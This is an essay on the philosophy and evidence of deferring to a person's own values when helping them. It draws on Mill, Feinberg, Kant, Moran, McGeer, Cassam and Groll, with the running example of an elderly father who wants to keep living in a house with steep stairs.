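# The Presumption of Deference to a Person's Own Values in Helping Them

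## What it means to help someone by their own values

Anyone who tries to improve another person's life needs some idea of what would improve it. The presumption of deference is the default that helpers start from the person's own values and depart from them only for good reason. Helpers include friends, relatives, doctors, charities, officials and advisers. Philosophers have mostly treated the subject as a question about paternalism, which is roughly interference with people for their own good, and many still begin from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Psychologists and doctors have studied it through experiments on how well people know their own minds and how well relatives can speak for them. Courts have had to rule on it when patients refuse treatment.

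An elderly man lives alone in a house with steep stairs. He is of sound mind, has already fallen once, and values independence over safety. He wants to stay where he is. His daughter wants to help him, and she lies awake worrying about the stairs. Their arguments are usually about three things at once: what he cares about, what will happen if he stays, and who decides.

### What he cares about

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius describes values as the goals that people plan around and use to judge how well their lives are going. Values are steadier than preferences and more deeply rooted in emotion. In her example, a woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, minds missing her child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks how her life is going. A preference is only a wish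 for one option over another. It may pass by the evening, and the person who has it may not think it worth satisfying.

By this test the father's independence is a value. He arranges his week around doing his own shopping, he is proud of managing, and he would think his life had got worse if somebody else ran his kitchen. His wish not to discuss the stairs at Sunday lunch is a preference, so his daughter can raise the subject without going against anything he values. Older people in interview studies talk about independence in much the same way. *What matters to people aged 80 and over regarding ambulatory care?*, a review of such studies, found that independence was closely connected to self-esteem and a sense of control. The people interviewed also acknowledged that they needed help to stay independent, so an offer of help need not conflict with that value.

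People value some things largely as a route to others, as a runner may value marathons for the sake of health, and some things as a way of living out a broader value, as playing the piano is a way of valuing music (both examples are Tiberius's). The father might value his house in either way, or he might love it for itself because he raised his children there. If the house is only a route to independence, a ground-floor flat with its own front door might do as well, and his insistence on the house rests on a belief about means that his daughter can question. If he loves the house itself, the flat would be a loss even if it kept him independent. Tiberius describes a similar problem with Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, though she has no talent for it. A friend who wants to help Jane has to think about how else she could create and accomplish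 something, and whether she could change course.

The daughter cannot infer any of this from her father's age, so she has to ask him, even though his ranking is common. In *Older people's goals of care in relation to frailty status*, van der Klei, Drewes and colleagues (2024) asked 1,278 Dutch people aged 70 and over to rate their goals in case of serious illness. Staying out of a nursing home was very important to 87% of them and staying independent to 84%, but extending life to only 31%. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for the over-fifties to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in length of life, independence, pain, memory and cost. Most put independence ahead of life expectancy, and a little under a quarter did the reverse. But in a British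 survey, *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions* (2024), more people put staying alive first (44%) than independence (33%) among the 884 who ranked their priorities.

### What will happen if he stays

The father says that he is careful and will not fall. That is a prediction, and valuing his independence doesn't make him better at predicting falls. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying subtypes and determinants of fall risk perception in older adults*, compared how 468 older people leaving a hospital in Hangzhou saw their own risk of falling with ward nurses' ratings on a standard scale. Compared with the nurses' ratings, 45.5% underestimated their risk, 23.1% overestimated it, and only 31.4% matched. The scale is fairly good but sometimes wrong, so these figures show a large disagreement with the scale, not how often the patients were mistaken.

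Carers, such as daughters, are not reliable judges of the risk of falling either. In *Falls risk perception among older adults and carers*, Hasan, Walsh and colleagues (2025) asked 76 Australian patients who had come to hospital after a fall, and 36 carers, three questions, including whether medicines raise the risk and whether someone who has fallen once is likely to fall again. On a scale the researchers devised themselves, 88% of the patients and 67% of the carers had a poor understanding of the risk. The sample of carers was small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

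So a helper can defer to a person about values without deferring about facts. The father's values are a reason to get the facts right, because he could lose the independence he is trying to protect if he falls badly. *A need to improve the assessment of environmental hazards for falls* (2018) lists loss of autonomy among the consequences of falls in later life, and names stairs and bathrooms as the most hazardous places in the home for falls that cause injury. According to *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures* (2026), home safety assessments led by occupational therapists help some older people, especially those who have already fallen, but recent trials of removing hazards from homes had mixed effects on falls. His daughter may therefore also be wrong about the facts if she is sure that a second handrail will keep him safe.

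Facts and values do meet at one point, in the weighing of risk. Suppose a specialist could tell the family that the father has a one in ten chance of a serious fall within the year. He has to take that number from someone who knows. Whether another year in his own house is worth that risk is a question about what he values, and the specialist can't answer it from medical training.

### Who decides

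The father and daughter might agree about his values and the risks and still disagree about who should make the final decision. She may also be right that he is making a mistake and still not be entitled to stop him. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) discusses a friend who asks for a loan that he will certainly use to harm himself, perhaps by buying drugs. Van Oosterum agrees with the philosopher David Enoch that nobody does wrong simply by believing, correctly, that the friend will spend the money badly. Any wrong would lie in acting on that belief. Likewise, the daughter can think her father foolish, and the hard question arises only when she starts to arrange his move.

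In the interviews for *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, relatives supported the autonomy of the person with dementia as long as nothing serious had gone wrong. Later, often after an injury or a visit from the police, they put safety ahead of the person's wishes. Those relatives were dealing with failing capacities as well as danger. The father in the example is still mentally capable, so his case raises the question of who should decide without also raising the question of whether he can.

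### What a presumption is

*A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. For Whately, a presumption in favour of something means that it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof lies on whoever disputes it. The presumption of innocence is a familiar example. Whately added that a presumption is not a claim about probability. A court that presumes a defendant innocent has not concluded that he probably is, and a daughter who presumes in favour of her father's values need not think they are probably the best values he could have.

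The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose account Godden and Walton also discuss, treats presumptions as rules for people who have to act before they can find out. Under such a rule, a person who knows one fact proceeds as though another were true, with allowance for exceptions. A helper's rule might be: if a person values something, proceed as though it matters to how well that person's life goes, unless something defeats the presumption. The father values independence, so his daughter looks for ways to keep him independent. She does not first have to prove that independence deserves its place in his life, because the burden of giving a reason falls on whoever wants to put safety first.

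A defeater is a consideration that removes or outweighs the presumption. An undercutting defeater shows that the person's judgment is unreliable in this case, while a rebutting defeater shows directly that it is wrong. Defeating a presumption does not refute the claim it favored; as Godden and Walton put it, the burden of proof merely resets. If the daughter learned that a new medicine was confusing her father, she could no longer start from his stated wishes, but this would not show that he ought to move.

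A helper can defer to a person's values and still disagree with that person. Suppose a father who prizes his independence tells his daughter to leave the loose stair carpet alone. If she defers to his values, she may well object that the carpet is the thing most likely to put him in a nursing home. Deferring to his values is different from obeying him, or from flattering him by saying he is as steady as he was at fifty. She can also tell him that she thinks he prizes independence too much. Tiberius expects friends and spouses to criticise one another's values sometimes, and thinks this goes best when they trust each other, know each other well and have some skill in saying hard things. She describes ways a helper might act against a person's current values, from giving advice to withdrawing support to using force, and holds that the more intrusive the action, the stricter the conditions for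 taking it.

In *Preparing for Care* (2026), a clinician describes a similar, real situation with her mother, who cares more about autonomy, normalcy and dignity than about surveillance. When her mother needs care, the daughter expects to explain those values as well as report symptoms.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The standard definition of paternalism comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who gives it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, on three conditions:

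- the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented;
- the one who interferes does so only in the belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or in some way promote that person's interests, values or good.

Van Oosterum illustrates the conditions with Frida, who likes fried chicken and whose local government taxes fried food for the sake of residents' health. The daughter would meet all three conditions if she quietly cancelled the repair of her father's boiler so that he had to move out before winter. If she only told him over lunch that he ought to move, she would not be interfering. If she cancelled the repair because she was tired of the drive, the third condition would fail and her act would not be paternalism, though it would hardly be better. Some cases are harder to classify. Dworkin wonders whether a wife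 who hides her sleeping pills from her suicidal husband has limited his liberty at all.

These conditions don't make paternalism wrong by definition. Van Oosterum reports that the mainstream view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always some reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Dworkin observes that the definition gives grounds for placing the burden of proof on either side, since the paternalist interferes with someone but also means to do that person good. Mill placed the burden on those who object to the interference when the person is a child, and on the one who interferes when the person is an adult of sound mind.

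*Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. In Mill's example, which Dworkin retells, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and does not understand the warnings people shout at him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him. If the father did not know that his banister was rotten, a soft paternalist could bar the stairs until he had heard about it, but only a hard paternalist could keep them barred afterwards.

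Dworkin separately distinguishes weak paternalists, who will interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who will also interfere with ends they think mistaken. For example, if a man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may restrain him.

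Paternalism and departing from a person's values are therefore different things. They often go together, though, and the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* expressly mentions acting contrary to a person's values or with indifference to them. If the father wants help relaying the garden path and his daughter gives him a fall alarm, she has helped by her own values without interfering in anything he does. But she would be interfering for the sake of what he values if she locked away his ladder without asking, because a fall from it would end the independence he prizes.

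### Three grounds for the presumption

On Godden and Walton's account, how much it takes to defeat a presumption depends on what supports it. The presumption of deference has three grounds. First, people usually know better than anyone else what they care about. Second, adults are entitled to run their own lives, so a helper who overrides a person's values may wrong him even while making him better off. Third, outsiders who substitute their judgment for his make errors too, either by misreading his values or by applying their own.

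Older arguments against paternalism already contain much of this. Arneson mentions one argument that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and another that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also titled *Paternalism*, finds both kinds of argument in Mill and holds that the argument from good results can establish only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban.

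Each ground needs different evidence. The claim about self-knowledge is partly philosophical, since it depends on what authority people have over their own minds. But psychologists can also test whether people know why they chose as they did, or how they will feel later. The claim about respect is a moral one that no experiment could establish, though surveys can show how people feel when a helper overrides them, and laws and professional codes show how far societies have committed themselves to it. Researchers can test the claim about outsiders directly, by separately asking a patient and a relative or doctor the same question. Van der Klei and colleagues describe health professionals as prone to be mistaken about older patients' goals, and Hanewinkel and colleagues cite studies in which professionals were often unaware of them. Evidence that people misread their own motives would weaken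 the argument from self-knowledge but not the argument from respect.

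## The argument that people know best what they care about

The best-known version of this argument is in the fourth chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill was writing against interference by legislatures and disapproving majorities, so parts of the argument fit a worried daughter less well. He limited the argument to adults of ordinary understanding and to conduct that doesn't affect other people's interests without their consent.

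### Mill's premises

One premise is Mill's claim that, on the subject of his own feelings and circumstances, the most ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". The claim is about a person's position, so he need not be wise for it to be true. The elderly man with the steep stairs knows what it is like to wake up in that house, and what it was like to spend a fortnight in his daughter's spare room. His daughter knows only what he tells her and what she sees on Sundays. He might still draw a foolish conclusion from what he knows, as Mill allows.

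Mill's next premise is that a person has more at stake in his own life than anyone else has, and so has a stronger motive to get it right. Mill calls other people's interest in him trifling by comparison, except in "cases of strong personal attachment". The exception is a large one here, because most of the people who help an old man with his stairs are attached to him. A daughter who lies awake worrying about the stairs may have thought about them more than he has. The premise gives a much stronger reason to defer to him when the helper is a housing officer with two hundred other tenants.

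The remaining premise is that outsiders rely on generalisations, which Mill says may be false, or may be true but not fit the person in front of them. Most people over eighty may be better off living on one floor, for example, but a man who gets all his exercise from his stairs may not be. Later in the chapter, Mill gives what he considers the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct, which is that when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He reasons that when the members of a majority judge duties to others, they are judging how conduct would affect themselves. When they condemn the way a man spends his Sunday, they are at best judging what is good for somebody else, and often they are only going by their own distaste. His examples include the Puritans, who put down music, dancing and public games wherever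 they had the power, and the American states that banned alcohol.

Mill considers an objection that would bypass all three premises. So many people have ruined themselves by gambling, drink and idleness that we can predict how a gambler will end up without knowing him personally, and there seems to be no reason to let each generation repeat the same mistakes. Part of Mill's reply is that he can easily imagine a public that interfered only where universal experience had settled the matter, but has never seen one. Because this reply is about how publics behave, it has much less force against a doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer but doesn't comment on his tastes. Mill would not object to her as long as she only tells him. He thinks people should offer each other advice and encouragement far more freely than good manners allow, and even press it on those who don't want it,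 provided that the person himself makes the final decision.

Mill concludes that the mistakes a person makes against advice do far less harm than letting other people force their idea of his good on him. But his premises show at most that the person is usually the better judge. Showing that he is the better judge in a given case would require knowing how often he goes wrong about such things, how often this particular outsider does, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A government that cannot examine cases one by one might reasonably adopt Mill's conclusion as a rule. For a daughter who knows her father well, the same premises support only a presumption in favor of his judgment. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls Mill's opposition to paternalism doctrinaire and absolutist, and thinks his arguments from good results are inadequate to support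 it.

### Feinberg on voluntary choice

In *Legal Paternalism*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1971) challenged paternalists on the question of knowledge. He observed that a state that coerces people for their own good seems to claim that it can often know their interests better than they do, much as a parent claims to know best about bedtime. He later recast the essay for *Harm to Self*, the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. There he argues mainly from sovereignty, the idea that a person's life is his own, so he may decide what to do with it even if he decides badly.

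Knowledge still matters in *Harm to Self* because of Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary. On Arneson's account of the test, a choice falls short of being fully voluntary if the person made it under duress, was wrong about a relevant fact, was too upset to think clearly, reasoned badly, or hardly considered it. A fully voluntary choice faithfully represents the person's stable values. Helpers can therefore use the test to judge how much a choice reveals about what someone cares about. If a man sells his house in the week after his wife's funeral, the sale reveals rather little. Feinberg also requires a higher degree of voluntariness when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse, so the sale would need more scrutiny than a decision to give up the newspaper.

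Arneson thinks voluntary choices and settled values are more loosely connected than this. People sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values. And someone's settled values may include a liking for rash decisions, so a choice he made in ten seconds could be entirely in character. A helper who has checked that a choice was voluntary still has to ask whether it fits the rest of the person's life.

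### Mill's exceptions

In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill had already laid down a presumption against government interference. He then went through the cases in which the usual reason for the presumption fails.

One exception concerns goods that people have not learned to appreciate. Mill thinks the buyer is generally the best judge of things that meet a physical want or gratify a taste, because nobody else can say whether he feels the want. He denies this of things whose use is to improve a person's mind or character. "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", he writes, and he adds that the people who need it most usually want it least. His main example is education. He thinks the state may offer better teaching than people would ask for, and may help to pay for it, but may not force or bribe anyone to attend its schools. The law may, however, oblige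 parents to see that their children get an elementary education. By the same reasoning, a friend might buy an opera ticket for a man who has never heard an opera and is sure he would hate it, while leaving him free to go home at the interval.

This exception is a problem because somebody has to decide who is uncultivated. In the *Principles*, Mill lets any well-meaning and tolerably civilised government assume it is more cultivated than the average citizen. Eleven years later, in *On Liberty*, he distrusts nearly everyone who makes that sort of assumption. The two books are easier to reconcile if the exception covers only goods the person has not tried. It would then not apply to someone who has sat through twenty operas and still hates them, since that person has ample inside knowledge of the matter.

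Mill makes another exception for people who bind themselves for ever to something they have never lived with. He says the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only where that person judges from actual experience, and especially from present experience. He wanted the law to be suspicious of perpetual contracts and to release people from them if they could make a good enough case, and he thought marriage the most important example. Feinberg, as Arneson presents him, gives the present self authority over the later one. If young people take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, their future regret is no ground for stopping them as long as the choice is voluntary enough. Mill's argument is weaker in this case because twenty-year-olds know little about being sixty, but Feinberg's still applies because the life at sixty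 will be theirs.

Mill says the foundation of the presumption breaks down entirely for infants and the insane. But in the same discussion he objects to the Factory Acts, which restricted women's working hours along with children's. He argues that women were as capable as men of managing their own concerns, and were held back by a law that gave their property to their husbands. Outsiders can be wrong about who is competent as well as about what is good for people. Mill also points out that the maxim about people knowing their own interests cannot cover what they do in the interest of others, such as giving to charity, where a donor who knows his own mind may still not know what the recipient needs.

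### Observing a mind and making it up

Mill never explains what a person's "means of knowledge" about his own feelings are. Philosophers call the special standing of what people say about their own minds "first-person authority", and they disagree about where it comes from.

On the access model, a person observes his own mind better than anyone else can. His desires and feelings are already there, and he detects them through an inner sense, while everyone else has to infer them from what he says and does. McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, compares this inner sense with the sense by which people can tell where their limbs are without looking.

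According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) entry, few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their own mental states. The entry gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but wrongly believes she doesn't, because a therapist she has faith in told her so. Perhaps the most widely accepted position is that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge of matters of fact, but not certain. The case for direct access is strongest for sensations such as pain, since many philosophers think there is no difference between how a pain seems and how it is. It is much weaker for values, which become apparent over months, through a person's plans and disappointments, rather than at a glance. Experiments on how people explain their choices raise further doubts, though the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who ran some of them, later conceded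 that they do not apply to choices with conscious causes.

The agency model starts from the way people answer questions about themselves. The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that if someone asks a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war, the man considers the state of the world rather than searching his mind for a belief. Richard Moran, whose work McGeer discusses at length, adds that someone who asks himself what he believes or wants is often making up his mind, and the conclusion he reaches is what he believes or wants. Moran suggests that first-person authority may be less about a person knowing best than about his opinion being his own business and up to him.

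Moran supports this with a thought experiment about a woman who observes her own mind with perfect accuracy but has no influence over what she observes. Her angers and loyalties come and go, and she can always say which ones she has. Something has gone badly wrong with her that more accurate observation would not fix, though a telepath who knew her mind just as well need not have anything wrong with him. If authority came from observation alone, the telepath would have as much of it as she does, and a sufficiently observant daughter would have as much say as her father about what he cares about.

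McGeer accepts most of this but pays more attention to what happens after someone has made up his mind. If a man says that he cares about his garden, he partly commits himself to behaving like someone who does, and other people hold him to it. When his conduct doesn't match his words, he can take them back, explain, apologise, or do the weeding. McGeer therefore thinks other people should treat what he says about himself as correct by default. They can override that default only if the rest of his behaviour is strong evidence against what he says and there is a reasonable account of how he lost his authority in this case. She also thinks that people owe one another this deference so far as they treat one another as responsible agents, which makes part of the argument about respect rather than knowledge.

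Moran and McGeer disagree about people who have to manage themselves. Moran thinks that a man who has to train himself into a desire, or get his friends to keep him to it, is passive towards it, as though someone had inflicted it on him. McGeer replies with two characters from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother, a clergyman, has pleaded a weak young man's case with the woman they both love. He is then tempted to stand by while the young man gambles away his chances. He doesn't trust his own resolution, so he tells the young man about the temptation, which makes it much harder to give in to. McGeer thinks he has as good a claim to his resolution as anyone whose resolutions take no effort. Bulstrode, a banker, has no such doubts. He tests everything he does by whether it serves God's cause, acts on the answer without hesitation, and ends up close to being a murderer. He cannot see that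 he is driven by a need to be important.

A person who admits that he wavers may be telling helpers exactly what he values, and Bulstrode's case shows that they can infer little from a fluent and confident account.

### Values as something people find out

Quassim Cassam criticizes philosophers for basing their theories of self-knowledge on easy cases. In *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), he distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort. People can get it wrong, they may have motives for getting it wrong because it affects how they see themselves, and others can reasonably challenge it. Cassam quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who regards it as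 common sense that those close to us may know better than we do what our strengths and weaknesses are and what way of living would make us happy.

If knowing your values is like knowing your character, you have to work out what they are from evidence. Cassam gives the example of Woody, a fastidious man who feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenage children's bedrooms or remembers leaving his desk untidy. He also catches himself thinking that if you want something done right you should do it yourself. From these feelings and thoughts he can infer that he cares about order, and from there that he is fastidious, though he could get either step wrong. Cassam also mentions the British politician Tony Benn, who asked himself in an early diary whether he was a socialist. To answer, Benn would have needed more than a moment's introspection, because he would have had to consider what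 he wanted, what he wanted to want, and how he habitually explained events.

Cassam does not conclude that other people know as much about Woody as Woody does. Woody's friends have only what he says and does, while Woody also has his dismay, irritation and passing thoughts. But they differ only in how much evidence they have, and Woody can share his by talking about it. Cassam also doesn't think that conduct settles what someone values. Friedrich Engels, for example, drank heavily and lived very well, but it would be hard to argue that he wasn't a socialist.

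In the same book Cassam argues against Moran's approach. Someone who wants to know whether he would like a vodka martini does not first work out what he rationally ought to want to drink, which is a much harder question. People's feelings also don't always match their conclusions. A man may decide after careful thought that his career matters less than his family, and find that a missed promotion still upsets him more than a missed birthday.

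### When a helper may doubt what someone says

Suppose the father says he values his independence, but over the past year he has let a neighbour take over his shopping, bills and most of his cooking, and he seems happier for it.

If the access model is right, his daughter should ask whether anything is distorting his view of himself, such as low mood, pride or a new medicine. If she finds nothing, his report should normally count for more than her view, because she is guessing from the shopping.

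On McGeer's version of the agency model, she should point out the mismatch to him and see what he does. If he admits that he has let things slide and takes over the shopping again, he has lived up to his claim, and it would be odd to say he had been wrong about himself all along. If he agrees with her but changes nothing for another year, the claim loses its standing, provided she can also explain why he keeps making it, perhaps because he thinks a man of his age ought to.

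On Cassam's account, the daughter could more easily be right. She has watched her father for forty years and may have noticed that he was never happier than when other people ran the house. But some of the evidence is available only to him, so she would do better to ask how he felt the first time the neighbour let himself in with a key than to ask whether he values independence. If he felt relief, they both learn something about what he values. If he felt ashamed and has been hiding it ever since, she has misread his cheerfulness.

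Cassam probably has the better account of how people come to know their values, but the agency model explains something he underplays. People can largely decide what to plan around and what to judge themselves by, so a sincere statement about these parts of a value does more than report on them. The emotions that go with a value don't follow decisions so readily, and about them a person is something like a well-placed witness. His word is the best single piece of evidence, but a helper may still doubt it, as she would any witness's, if he was in no state to notice, has a motive to see things one way, or is repeating what someone else told him, as Kate did.

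### Ends and means

In the opening example, the father had authority on what he cares about but very little on his chances of falling. Surprisingly, Mill is more confident in the *Principles* about people's judgment of means than of ends. He thinks that people who do a piece of work usually know better than a government how to do it, because they have more experience and a stronger interest in the result. But he thinks buyers are often not such good judges of what is worth having.

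Experience explains both cases better than the distinction between ends and means does. A weaver tries out his methods every day and soon sees whether they work. The father has had thousands of days to learn what he enjoys, but he has fallen only once. Mill's premise about knowledge therefore covers ends that a person has lived with and means that he uses often enough to see how they turn out. It gives little support to a person's judgment about rare dangers or ways of life he has never tried. The premise about motive does not fill this gap, because the man stepping onto the damaged bridge has everything at stake and still doesn't know about the damage.

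But Mill also said "circumstances", not only "feelings", and circumstances include many means. The father knows which stair is loose, that he comes down backwards when his knee is bad, and which neighbour would hear him shout. A falls specialist who doesn't ask him about these things may give advice that is good in general but doesn't suit his house.

A helper's knowledge of how to achieve someone's aims is also easy to abuse. Arneson describes someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking so that a woman called Sally will quit. Sally thinks she is weighing the risk against the pleasure by her own standards, but her adviser has already weighed them himself and chosen figures that lead to his answer. A helper who claims authority about the facts has to report them honestly, including those that favour a choice the helper dislikes.

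None of this supports the last step in Mill's argument, which goes from the premise that a person knows his own feelings and circumstances best to a conclusion about who should judge that person's good. Someone who thinks some lives are better than others, whatever the people living them care about, could accept everything Mill says about self-knowledge and still deny that the father is the best judge of how he ought to live.

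## The argument from respect for autonomy

Suppose the daughter understands what her father cares about, she is right about the stairs, and he would be happier in the ground-floor flat. Most people would still say she may not move him there against his will. They think the decision is his, and they can't be relying on the idea that he is the better judge, because in this case he isn't.

Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, thinks that autonomous people, meaning people who govern their own lives, can be mistaken about their good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He therefore rejects the view that a person's own aims settle what is good for him, which someone might use to avoid the conflict between respecting a person's decisions and doing what is good for him. If that view were true, insulin would no longer be in the interest of a woman with diabetes once she autonomously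 decided to stop taking it. Kious also thinks that it is usually wrong to interfere with autonomous people's decisions. If he is right on both points, the reason not to force insulin on the woman has to be something other than her good.

### Kant on whose idea of happiness counts

In the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant discusses duties that nobody may compel another person to perform. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that these are first of all duties to adopt certain ends. Kant names two such ends, one's own perfection and other people's happiness, and says we can't exchange them for our own happiness and other people's perfection. A daughter, for example, has a duty to promote her father's happiness but not to perfect him, because a person perfects himself by setting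 his ends according to his own idea of duty, and she can't do that for him.

Kant says that a helper can benefit someone "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness", except when helping young children and the insane. His example of getting this wrong is forcing a gift on somebody. Elsewhere in the same work he repeats that people decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness, but adds that a helper who disagrees with them about what will make them happy may refuse them many things, unless they have a right to demand those things as their own.

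Kant gives helpers a duty not to impose their own idea of happiness, but no duty to assist with everything a person wants. Suppose the father wants to clear his own gutters and asks his daughter to buy him a longer ladder. She thinks he will break his neck. On Kant's account she may refuse, and she needn't pretend that she can't afford it. If she has borrowed his old ladder, she has to give it back, because it is his. She also may not have a stairlift installed as a present without his consent.

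The duty to help also leaves a lot of room for choice, since no rule can specify exactly how to help or how much. Baron and Fahmy say that a helper may choose which of a person's ends to promote by asking which will make that person happy, although Kant doesn't require this. The daughter could turn down the ladder and drive her father to his bowls club instead. They argue that the duty covers personal projects as well as desperate need. It doesn't cover immoral ends, and a helper should not tempt someone into doing something that may later trouble his conscience.

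Kant also thinks that putting someone under an obligation humbles him, so a rich benefactor should act as though the other person honors him by accepting or, better still, help in complete secrecy. Kant even doubts that a rich man's help to the needy always counts as beneficence, because the inequality between them is largely the result of unjust government.

Respect is also one ground for pragmatic subjectivism, the view that helpers should go by people's own conceptions of well-being, whichever theory of well-being is true. But Kant allows helpers to refuse, which shows that respect alone supports a much stronger duty to let the father run his own life than to hand him his ladder.

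### Feinberg on sovereignty

Kant mainly discusses what it takes to benefit someone. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) asks what a person may keep everyone else out of, including benefactors. He thinks adults run their own lives by right, as a sovereign nation governs itself, and not by permission, like a region whose central government could end its home rule. A person's territory includes his body, privacy, property and at least the most important decisions about how to live, such as what career to enter, whom to marry and whether to have children.

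Within that territory, a person's consent is necessary and sufficient. A surgeon may not sterilize a man who hasn't agreed to it. If the man asks for the operation and the surgeon is willing, the state may not forbid it on the ground that it is imprudent. Because the surgeon must be willing, Feinberg leaves professionals some of the freedom to refuse that Kant leaves the daughter.

Feinberg insists that personal sovereignty, like national sovereignty, is all or nothing. A foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighters over its capital does, though the fighters are a more serious matter. A liberal who doesn't mind seat belt laws should therefore define personal sovereignty more narrowly, so that it protects critical decisions absolutely and trivial ones not at all, rather than describe the laws as small violations of autonomy that safety can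 outweigh. By this reasoning, a daughter who secretly replaces her father's butter with margarine has to argue that his choice of breakfast falls outside his sovereignty, even if the change is small.

How much this differs from Mill depends on how a person's right to run his own life is related to his good. Feinberg says that one could value the right only because using it promotes a person's good, but then the right no longer applies when using it doesn't. One could instead claim that interference always does a person more harm than it prevents. That would have suited Mill, but Feinberg thinks Mill never showed this for every case and could not have. Some philosophers treat autonomy and well-being as equally basic and weigh them against each other in each case. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg holds that a person's life is his own, so the right is basic and takes precedence even when using it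 will harm him.

Feinberg admits that he can't demonstrate this. He hopes that readers will recognize it in their attitudes to themselves, and many probably will. But even if they recognize that their lives are their own, it doesn't follow that nothing can outweigh that fact. Governments often limit people's autonomy to protect others, for example by making them drive slowly past schools. *How wrong is Paternalism?* argues that neither well-being nor autonomy can explain why interference should be so much harder to justify when it protects the person acting than when it protects someone else. Feinberg would have to reply that a person's sovereignty covers risks to himself but not risks to others. That reply states the limit he wants without giving an independent reason for it. The objection does much less damage to the modest claim that there is always some reason not to override a person's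 sovereignty.

### The insult in taking over

People often resent well-meant interference more than they regret whatever they lost by it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin treats this as central to paternalism. On her definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, one person behaves paternalistically towards another when she substitutes her own judgment or agency for his, about his interests or other matters legitimately under his control, because she regards her own as in some respect better.

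Unlike most writers on paternalism, Shiffrin does not require that the paternalist aim at the other person's good. Suppose the father is writing a eulogy for his brother, and his daughter rewrites it overnight because she is the better writer. She may not be thinking of his welfare, but she has still taken over something that was his to do, and he might be angrier about this than about the stairlift. Shiffrin also thinks someone can behave paternalistically while acting within her rights, if her only motive is disrespect for the other person's agency.

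It is hard to say exactly what the insult is. The daughter's belief that she writes better isn't enough, since it may be true and, as van Oosterum and Enoch hold, a correct low opinion of someone's judgment does him no wrong. Groll used to favor the idea that paternalism is wrong because its motive is insulting, but by 2018 critics of that view had more or less persuaded him. He now stresses what the word "substitute" implies. When the daughter substitutes her judgment for her father's, she puts it where his belonged, whereas a substitute winger in hockey takes nothing that belonged to the player he replaces. If Groll is right, the complaint about insult depends on a prior claim about whose decision it was.

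### Bob and Carl

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012), an earlier paper, is about what it means to treat a decision as somebody else's. It begins with Bob, who is in hospital after a stroke and needs minor surgery to place a feeding tube. Without the tube, he won't get enough nutrition to survive. He understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but he refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor may try to change Bob's mind but must not operate.

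Carl needs the same tube. He is somewhat confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He does understand that getting the tube means having surgery, and he is adamant that he doesn't want it. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so there are no earlier instructions to follow, and a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose the surrogate decides against the tube because Carl is so set against it. She and Bob's doctor could then give the same explanation, that the patient needs the tube but isn't getting it because he doesn't want it.

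Groll's main point is that these words express two different reasons. Bob's refusal works like an order that only he has the authority to give. His will is structurally decisive, which means that it excludes his good from the doctor's deliberations instead of outweighing it. Groll explains this by comparing demands with claims. We can sensibly tell someone that his demand is a reason to comply even though no good will come of it, but not that his claim is a reason to believe it even though it is certainly false.

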